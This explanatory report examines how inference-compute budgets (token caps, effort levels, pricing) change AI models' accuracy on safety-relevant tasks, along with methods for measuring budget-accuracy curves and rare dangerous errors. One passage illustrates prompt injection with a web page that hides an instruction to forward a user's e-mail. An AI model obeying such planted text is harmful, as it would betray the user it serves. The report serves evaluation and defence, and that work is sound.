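# Inference-compute budgets for AI systems and the accuracy of answers on safety-relevant tasks

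## What an inference budget is and which tasks it puts at risk

An inference budget is the most computation an AI system may use on one query or task, usually measured in tokens, money or time. Inference means running a trained model, so the budget limits how much work the model does on a question without changing the model itself. On many tasks, a language model answers more accurately when it computes for longer, but on others the extra computation makes no difference or makes the answer worse. Whoever sets the budget therefore affects the error rate, often without having measured it. On some tasks, those errors can injure someone or allow an attack to succeed.

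### How a model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Input tokens are everything the model reads: the question, the operator's instructions, and any accompanying documents. Output tokens are everything it writes. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that writes an intermediate trace, working through the question step by step, before answering, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The tokens in that trace are called reasoning tokens, and they count as output tokens, as the answer does.

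Reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers but charges for it at the output rate. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, puts the amount at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The guide's sample usage record shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or about 86%, were hidden reasoning.

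Lengthening a single trace is serial spending. Parallel spending divides the budget among several separate attempts and combines the results, for instance by taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for school students, with one attempt at each. Voting among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to re-rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The last 10 points took more than fifteen times as many attempts as the vote. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples of up to 64,000 reasoning tokens each. The maximum is therefore more than 16 million tokens for one multiple-choice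 question, though the model probably used fewer, since it tends to stop early.

Agents also use compute to reread their earlier steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including every model call and tool use. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the growing history at each step. Suppose an agent starts from 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at every step. Over n steps it reads 5,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens, which is 2.7 million for 50 steps and almost four times as many, 10.4 million, for 100.

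Providers reduce this cost by storing the history they have already processed and charging less to reread it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million fresh input tokens, $5 to store them for five minutes and $0.20 to reread them. Reading in the 50-step run above would cost $10.80 without storage and about $1 with it. Either way, a limit that counts only the tokens a model writes excludes all this reading.

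### What a limit covers

A limit on each model call is the simplest to apply. Both companies let developers cap the number of tokens in a single response, including reasoning. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. It advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

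A cap on each call does not limit the total compute a task uses. An agent can make fifty calls that each stay under the cap, and a harness that retries failed calls can multiply the total again. A per-task limit has to count usage across the whole trajectory. Anthropic has a trial version of such a limit. AllThings.How, a how-to site, describes it as advisory, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens.

A per-user limit counts each user's usage separately, and a per-period limit restarts the count at set intervals. Services often combine the two in quotas. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send it 30 messages a week. This quota limited the number of messages but not the computation used to answer each one.

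Any of these limits can be hard or soft. A hard limit stops generation from outside the model when the count reaches it, which caps the cost but may cut an answer off partway. Developers instruct or train the model to stay within a soft limit, but the model can overrun it. This usually lets the model finish its answer, but doesn't guarantee the cost.

### Where limits come from

Price is the most visible source of inference budgets. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, a query that uses 10,000 reasoning tokens costs $0.20, and a million such queries cost $200,000, not counting the input or the visible answer. The same number of reasoning tokens would cost $100,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $400,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard rates in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. OpenAI generally charges the same price per token at all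 of a model's reasoning levels, so the cost depends on the number of tokens. An operator who cuts average reasoning on Opus 5.5 from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 saves $160,000 on a million queries. The effect on accuracy depends on the budget-accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the computation allowed and differs from task to task.

Response time is also a reason to limit the inference budget, because a model generates tokens one after another while the user waits. AI Central's *The Thinking Dial*, a newsletter article from February 2026, gives response times for one query of 200 milliseconds at low effort and 30 seconds or more at maximum effort. It cites no measurement, so the numbers are best read as an order of magnitude.

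Because hardware is scarce, providers charge more for faster responses. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate in its fastest mode and at 40% off for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. The model and the tokens are the same in both cases, so the price difference reflects how soon the chips must be available. Providers also ration access through rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send. Anthropic sorts its customers into Start, Build and Scale tiers with successively higher limits.

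Context length, the most text a model can handle at once, is another limit. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Reasoning tokens take up space in the window even though the customer cannot see them, so a long document or agent history leaves less room for reasoning.

### How reasoning became adjustable

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published a plot showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME rose with the computation spent at test time. The first users could not control that amount, but in December OpenAI (2024) added a `reasoning_effort` setting for developers. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported a price of $60 for every 750,000 words o1 generated, or roughly a million tokens, which is three times the current rate for Opus 5.5.

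In February 2025, Anthropic instead let developers set a "thinking budget" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a number of tokens. The number was a maximum, and Anthropic cautioned that the model might not use all of it, especially above 32,000. Several providers have since replaced token counts with named levels. Docker, whose software connects to many providers, documents a token count for Google's Gemini 2.5 and four named levels for Gemini 3. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that contain a numeric thinking budget, according to AllThings.How. By July 2026, Raschka counted five or six effort settings on each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

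Providers now call these settings reasoning effort, and they are soft limits. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the five levels from `low` to `max`, calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The hard limit is a separate parameter, `max_tokens`, which covers reasoning and reply together. At lower effort levels, Claude also makes fewer tool calls. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5, at `low` and with long agent prompts, is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. On a safety-relevant task, leaving out a check may matter more than shortening the reasoning.

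The same level name can also mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so `high` produces different amounts of reasoning on the two. The default level can change as well. Claude Opus 5 defaults to `high`, while Opus 5.5 defaults to `medium`. An operator who tested a system on Opus 5 and upgraded to Opus 5.5 without setting the level has unintentionally lowered the system's budget.

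### Four kinds of safety-relevant task

A task is safety-relevant if a wrong answer can injure someone, assist misuse, let an attacker succeed or hide a danger. The error to watch for is different in each case.

One task at risk is giving advice, such as when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler who weighs 11 kilograms. The most serious error is a plausible answer that is wrong in the dangerous direction, such as too high a dose or reassurance when the child needs a hospital. Sending a healthy child to the doctor is also an error, but a much less harmful one, and a plain accuracy score gives both the same weight.

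An AI system should decline harmful requests. If someone asks how to synthesize a nerve agent and says it is research for a novel, the error is complying. Refusing a chemistry student's ordinary question is the opposite error, and testers have to count it too, because otherwise a system that refused everything would look perfect. OpenAI reported results on both errors for o1-preview and the older GPT-4o. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% and GPT-4o to 71.4%. In an internal test of harmless borderline requests, o1-preview complied with 93.0% and GPT-4o with 91.0%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

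Attackers can also plant instructions in material that the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a web page that an assistant is summarising might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's e-mail to a stranger, and the assistant fails if it obeys them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet prevented 88% of such attacks when the model operated a computer, up from 74% without them. That average understates the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than that.

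The remaining kind of task is the test for dangerous capabilities, which a developer runs before release to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A failed answer here harms nobody by itself, but if the model failed because its budget ran out, the developer may wrongly record that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's results from a programming olympiad suggest how much a larger budget can raise a score. A model trained from o1 scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field, when it could make 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's grader identified the correct submissions, and someone misusing a model may not have that help. Still, a tester who had used only the smaller budget would have badly underrated the model.

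The same caution applies to real safety decisions, such as Anthropic's 2025 conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need stronger safeguards than its predecessors. In Anthropic's trials of tasks related to weapons production, people with access to the model got further than people without it, but every attempt contained critical failures. That result applies to the amount of computation the trials allowed and might not hold with more.

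### Ceilings and promises

An inference "budget" can mean a commitment to use at most a given amount of compute (a ceiling) or at least that amount (a floor). A finance department wants a ceiling, but a hospital that tested a triage assistant at high effort needs a floor, because the error rates it measured apply only if the deployed system reasons about as much as the tested one did. A developer testing for weapons capabilities also needs a floor, ideally no lower than the amount of compute a determined misuser could afford.

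Simple software outside the model can enforce a token limit by counting tokens and stopping generation at the limit, regardless of what the model would have written next.

A maximum token limit cannot guarantee that a model does a promised amount of reasoning, because the model can stop too soon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally stopped short of its thinking budget in Anthropic's own mathematics tests, and raising a maximum that a model does not reach has no effect. An operator can instead choose a higher effort level, or insert text to prolong the reasoning, which researchers call budget forcing. Someone must still check that the computation took place, and the customer usually has only the provider's own token count to go by. A provider that bills by the token earns more from longer reasoning, while one that charges a flat subscription keeps the savings from shorter reasoning. A contract that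 specifies only a maximum of 64,000 tokens does not protect the customer from short reasoning, because a response that reasons for 300 tokens complies with it.

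## Measuring accuracy at different budgets

Choosing a floor or a ceiling requires a budget-accuracy curve for the task. The operator usually has to measure this curve because published scores often come without a budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores, including research papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not state how many answers the model could submit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

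### Setting up the test

The budget should be the only thing that changes between runs. The tester therefore fixes the model version, prompts, tools and harness, including any rule for summarising old steps when the context window fills. The tester should also set reasoning effort explicitly, since providers change the defaults.

An agent limited to 50 steps or ten minutes may stop long before it reaches its token cap, and the accuracy curve then looks flat because the agent couldn't use the larger token budget. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, saw this in tests of coding agents. They asked GLM-5.3 flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to write a circuit simulator. The simulator failed on all ten test circuits when the model had 100 turns, but passed when it had 200.

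The tester also has to confirm that the cap works. Liu and colleagues' early runs of GLM-5.3 flash, including the two above, had no output cap because their software set it in a request field that the provider accepted but ignored. They corrected the field, checked that the provider now applied the cap, and repeated the affected runs. A tester can catch this fault quickly by setting a cap of a few hundred tokens on a hard question and checking whether the response stops there.

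Budgets should rise by a constant factor, because accuracy tends to depend more on the ratio between budgets than on the difference between them. Doubling from 1,000 tokens to 64,000 covers the range with seven budgets. Steps of 1,000 would require 64 budgets, and half of them would lie above 32,000, where neighbouring budgets hardly differ. The range should extend at least one step below the smallest budget the operator is considering and one step above the largest. Where a provider offers effort levels instead of token counts, the tester can run each level and plot its accuracy against the number of tokens the model used.

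Each task needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next. The tester should run the tasks in random order, with the budgets mixed. Otherwise, if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update could look like an effect of the budget.

Pilditch (2026) calculates in *Knowing When to Stop* that running 200 tasks of 1,000 questions five times each takes a million model calls. Doing this at seven budgets would take seven million. His software, optstop, reduces the number of runs by tracking a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true accuracy. It stops testing a question or group of questions when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials of about 200 questions, with ten runs of each question, it cut 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average and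 by 2.2 at most.

An error of 2.2 points is tolerable in an overall score, but it can exceed the difference in score between two neighbouring budgets. The precision target therefore has to be smaller than the difference the tester hopes to detect. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests using the tool first in "shadow mode", where the full test runs as planned and the tool only reports where it would have stopped.

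### What to record

For every run, the tester should record how many tokens the model used, how the run ended and any errors in the answer. The token limit is a poor substitute for the number used, since models often stop before reaching it.

How a run ended matters because truncated and wrong answers have different causes. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings and asked them to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 at high effort succeeded 62% of the time with an output limit of 16,000 tokens and 92% with 128,000. Without a record of truncation, the 62% would look like a limit of the model's ability. Across the models and tasks they tested, running out of tokens was the main cause of failure.

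Raising the token limit does not always fix truncated answers. Jain and Velingker reran five queries on which Claude Opus 4.6 had run out of tokens at 16,000, this time with a limit of 64,000. It ran out again on some, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. Refusals also need their own category. On one of the easier tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 87%, and all its failures were refusals.

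On a safety-relevant task, the tester also grades errors by severity, using categories written down before the test. For the question about a toddler's paracetamol dose, these might be a correct answer, needless caution, a dangerous answer and no usable answer. The tester plots a separate curve for each category, because overall accuracy can rise while dangerous errors become more common. Suppose a model with a budget of 4,000 tokens gives 80 correct answers out of 100, runs out of tokens on 15 and gives 5 dangerous answers. At 16,000 tokens, it gives 90 correct answers, runs out on 2 and gives 8 dangerous ones.

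### The AISI benchmark study

McFadyen and colleagues applied one procedure to many tasks over an unusually wide range of budgets. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They ran each model on five benchmarks. They also included earlier results from two sets of hacking exercises, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

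The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per trajectory on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, to 100 million on the longest hacking exercise. Everything the tested model read and wrote counted toward the cap. Each model call also had a separate limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and all models ran at high effort or above. When an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older steps with a summary written by the model.

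Models could also submit up to 999 answers per trajectory. After each one, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. In one condition, the model received no feedback on correctness, only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, which used oracle feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and ended the trajectory at the first success. A second language model ended a trajectory after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

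Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition. With 398 tasks in the main experiment, that comes to almost 24,000 trajectories. The hacking exercises also had five attempts per task, but only with oracle feedback.

To draw the curve, the researchers took the best submission in each trajectory. For trajectory i, let sᵢ be that submission's score, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the trajectory first reached that score. The trajectory's credit at a budget of t tokens is then:

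Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 if κᵢ > t

The height of the curve at t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all N trajectories, (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t). Suppose three of four trajectories reach a correct answer, after 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve is then at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million.

This calculation uses one long run to find the result at every smaller budget. It works only if the model would have done the same thing under the smaller limit. The tester needs separate runs if the model is told its remaining budget, because it may then work faster or skip checks, or if it is set to a lower effort level, because it then reasons differently from the start.

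### How much the larger budgets added

The researchers compared accuracy at the cap with accuracy at the budget other testers typically use. Where typical budgets varied, they used the largest. The table gives their average gain across models in percentage points, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column, calculated from their figures, is each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

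| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64K | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |

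On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so the average poorly predicts the gain for any one model. FrontierMath also has only 12 tasks here, so a single unusual problem can change its score substantially. Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, hardly rose.

TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because it was measured from the largest typical budget, and the cap was only 1.4 times that. Over that range, accuracy rose faster relative to the increase in tokens than it did on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute's own account of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Both descriptions are accurate, but the larger gain is more relevant to an operator now running an agent at 1 million tokens.

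The gains also come partly from extra attempts. Published tests of Humanity's Last Exam normally accept one answer, whereas this harness repeatedly prompted the system for another. The larger budget raised accuracy by 15.5 points with oracle feedback and by 8.3 points without it. An operator whose system answers once and stops has no reason to expect either gain from a higher token limit alone.

The researchers also measured the effect of resubmission directly, by comparing the score on the first submission with the best level reached later. Averaged over both conditions, the gain was 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Reaching 90% of the gain took 3 or 4 submissions on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it took 5 with feedback and 14 without.

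Most runs ended without using up their tokens. In the condition without feedback, repeated answers ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share, 34%, exhausted the budget. Runs that stop early cannot add successes near the cap, so a curve may be flat because this harness had no way to use the remaining tokens. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a different harness might use them better.

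Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded on them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. A curve measured on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark, so an upgraded model needs a new test even when the provider's average score has gone up.

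### Testing for a plateau

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget. If y is accuracy in percentage points, the slope is:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain per doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives the gain per tenfold increase. A curve that rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 63% at 10 million has a slope of 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The researchers counted a curve as a plateau if its slope was below 1 point, meaning it rose less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

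By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the shorter hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

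Under this rule, one or two late successes can determine whether a curve counts as a plateau. A benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each has 500 trajectories per model and condition. If one trajectory first succeeds in the last doubling, it adds 0.2 points, which gives a slope of 0.7, and the curve counts as a plateau. If two do, the slope is 1.3 and the curve counts as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 trajectories, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. The researchers call the rule a descriptive convention, and it is too fragile to justify a spending limit on a safety-relevant task.

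An equivalence test is a better basis for a decision. Pilditch used one to check that stopping early had not changed his scores, and it also works for comparing two budgets. The tester first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say one point. After the test, they calculate an interval for the difference in accuracy between the two budgets and call the curve flat only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. An interval from −2 to +4 includes zero, but choosing the smaller budget could still lose four points of accuracy.

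Such a test needs more questions than most benchmarks have. If the two budgets produce different results on 5% of questions, with as many improvements as losses, the tester needs about 1,900 questions to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy to one percentage point either side of zero. With 100 questions, the interval would extend more than four points each way, and the tester could not tell a plateau from a moderate slope.

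Repeated runs of one question do not count as separate questions in this calculation, because a question that is hard on one run is usually hard on the next. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for this. Its report on the method, AI 800-3, applies them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques, and they also estimated the difficulty of each question.

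If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do. That may be acceptable to an operator choosing a budget limit, who can do without the last few points of accuracy, but someone testing whether a model is dangerous has stopped at too small a budget.

### The best answer and the delivered answer

A curve that credits the best submission so far cannot fall as the budget grows, so it cannot show where extra computation makes answers worse. Suppose an agent submits a correct answer after 400,000 tokens and a wrong one after 900,000. The curve gives it full credit at every budget from 400,000 tokens up, but a user whose system returns the latest answer would get the right one at a budget of 500,000 and the wrong one at 1 million.

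At each budget, the tester should score the answer the user would receive if the system stopped there, because that is the accuracy someone deploying the system needs to know. That answer might be the first submission, the last one or one chosen by a selection step. If the limit cuts the response off before any answer appears, the run counts as having no answer.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by rescoring the runs without feedback, using only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. But they also report a 12.7-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro from the first submission to the best, so the finding of no drop can only apply to the last submission.

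The paper's other figures imply that models' first submissions on Humanity's Last Exam were right about 24% of the time. Counting the best of all their submissions raises this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. The 50% figure applies only where something can tell the model that it is wrong, as a good set of software tests can for a programming agent. A chatbot answering a medical question has no such feedback.

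The researchers found the same effects of longer trajectories and of parallel attempts under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions closed much of the gap on some benchmarks. An operator could add such a selector, but would then need to count its tokens in the budget and its mistakes in the measured error rate.

The same problem arises when a budget is split across parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trajectory with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. At the cap, splitting raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6% and on TerminalBench from 65.7% to 72.0%. Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro each rose by 2.8 points. Splitting helped on Humanity's Last Exam at budgets of about 219,000 tokens or more, but on the other three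 benchmarks it helped only near the cap, because each attempt needs a long run to make progress. Splitting lowered the FrontierMath score for three of the newer models.

Users benefit from these gains only if something picks out the right attempt. OpenAI's result for o1 with 64 attempts is different because a vote among the attempts produced a single answer.

A test for dangerous capabilities should credit a model's best submission, because a person misusing the model may be able to try each answer and keep the one that works. But the resulting curve of accuracy against budget should not be used to predict how often a deployed system will be right.

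### How many tests a rare error needs

An average score settles within a few hundred tests, but a rare and serious error may not appear in them at all. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

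If 100 tests produce no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tests without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. With one dangerous answer in 3,000 tests, the rate could be as high as 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no second error, to show that it is below 0.1%.

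The requirement applies at each budget separately, because a clean result at 16,000 tokens does not establish that the system is safe at 4,000. Testing six budgets takes 18,000 tests in total. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 0.1% at all six, the chance of getting at least one clean result by luck would be 26%. Keeping that chance at 5% takes about 4,800 tests per budget.

Comparing budgets is even harder. If the smaller budget doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, a conventional test needs about 23,500 questions at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An operator who cannot run that many questions can still set a maximum acceptable error rate and test whether the error rate at the chosen budget stays below it.

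Testing short answers is fairly cheap. Generating 3,000 answers on Opus 5.5, with 10,000 reasoning tokens per answer, costs $600 in total. Running 3,000 tests on an agent that uses 10 million tokens per task takes 30 billion tokens. Most teams will have to accept a looser bound for agents or test the most dangerous step on its own.

Asking 300 questions ten times each provides less information than 3,000 independent tests, because a model that gets a particular drug interaction wrong will probably do so on most of the ten runs. Repeats also can't reveal errors on questions outside the set. Statisticians correct for the correlation between repeats by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent tests. If none of them produces an error,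 the upper bound on the error rate is 0.55% instead of 0.1%. For rare errors, adding new questions is therefore more useful than adding repeats.

Software that stops tests early needs care when errors are rare. Pilditch's optstop requires an interval five times narrower when a model's success rate is below 1%, because a rare success can be the most important finding in a test for dangerous capabilities. This safeguard does not apply when the success rate is near 100%, as it would be for a deployed system that rarely makes errors. A tester could trigger the safeguard by recording each dangerous error as a "success", but the default settings would still allow an interval one percentage point wide, ten times the 0.1% rate in question, so it is simpler to fix the number of tests in advance.

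The grader's mistakes also matter when errors are this rare. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark Humanity's Last Exam and compared a sample of its marks with those of two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers (0.05%, 95% interval 0.01% to 0.26%) and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones (12%). At that rejection rate, a grader would report about 360 errors in 3,000 correct responses.

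Automatic checks written as ordinary code can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own grading programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case. On a safety-relevant task, a qualified person should therefore review every answer the grader marks as dangerous and a random sample of those it passes.

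## Why a tight limit produces wrong answers, and why a loose one sometimes does

A budget-accuracy curve shows where errors become more common but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Raising the cap helps when responses run out of tokens, but not when the model stops before reaching the cap. Some errors also become more common as the budget grows.

### Reasoning cut off before the answer

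If a hard limit stops generation before the model finishes reasoning, the user gets no answer, or only what the software can extract from the unfinished reasoning.

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran the model with reasoning on and off, and applied the same cap on total output in both modes.

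| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Traces that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

Reasoning drew level only at 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per question against 153 without it.

Truncation explains most of the loss. At 512 tokens, the model was right on 99.0% of the questions where it finished reasoning and on 31.8% of the rest. Nie and colleagues write accuracy at a budget of b tokens as a mixture of the two:

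accuracy(b) = F(b) × A + (1 − F(b)) × B

Accuracy at a budget of b tokens is F(b) × A + (1 − F(b)) × B, where F(b) is the share of traces that finish within b tokens, A is the accuracy of the finished traces and B is the accuracy of the unfinished ones. At 512 tokens this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The formula is true by definition, but an operator can use it to estimate accuracy across budgets from a small sample of trace lengths. Estimates from pilots of 50 questions had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

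By the same formula, reasoning would match the 93.1% that Qwen3-8B scored without it only if (93.1 − 31.8)/(99.0 − 31.8), or 91%, of traces finished. A cap that lets most traces finish can therefore still leave accuracy lower than it would be without reasoning. The required share may be higher than 91%, because the traces that finish early probably belong to the easiest questions, and accuracy on finished traces may fall as the cap rises.

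Even these scores overstate the capped model's accuracy, because the researchers' software searched unfinished traces for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number in the text. Users of a service that hides the reasoning and returns only completed answers would have no trace to search, so they would get a correct answer to 37% of the questions at 512 tokens instead of 57%, and to about 1% at 256 tokens instead of 18%.

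Upgrading the model can make an existing cap too tight. At 512 tokens with reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%, against 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. The 27B model finished only 0.7% of its traces. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but the newer models' training is at least as likely an explanation, because the 8B model belongs to an older generation and the 27B model did slightly better than the 9B. Reasoning still lowered the 27B model's accuracy at a cap of 4,096 tokens, from 98.0% with reasoning off to 87.5% with it on.

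The same thing happens on questions about images. In *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, Skywork AI's multimodal team (2025) tested its 38-billion-parameter model on MMMU, a set of such questions from many academic subjects. The model scored 61.6% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 67.7% with about 2,000, 72.3% with 4,000, 75.2% with 8,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. With reasoning off it scored 68.9%, slightly higher than with reasoning capped at about 2,000 tokens.

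The average response with reasoning on was only 1,272 tokens long, but a minority of questions need much longer traces, and a cap based on the average would cut those off. The length that 95% or 99% of traces stay under is a better guide to setting the cap.

A tight limit can produce wrong answers even on easy questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding its median. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, averaged 6,066 tokens per response and scored 72.2%. A cap of 1,024 tokens reduced its score to 53.5%. The same cap reduced the score of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant with longer traces, from 69.5% to 44.3%. (The paper's introduction reports a drop from 72% to 44%, which pairs the first model's uncapped score with the second model's capped one.) Plain Phi-4,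 which lacks this reasoning training, scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens, so it is clearly the better choice for these tasks at a cap of 1,024.

Models that reason concisely appear to lose less accuracy under a tight limit. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial and open models on four mathematics benchmarks with a budget of about 2,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 987 tokens and scored 69.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1,828 and scored 35.1%. Among the eight models that stayed within the budget, accuracy fell as average length rose, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the only exception. Two of the eight, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Next, solved no problems on the AIME and averaged exactly 2,048 tokens there, so every response evidently hit the cap.

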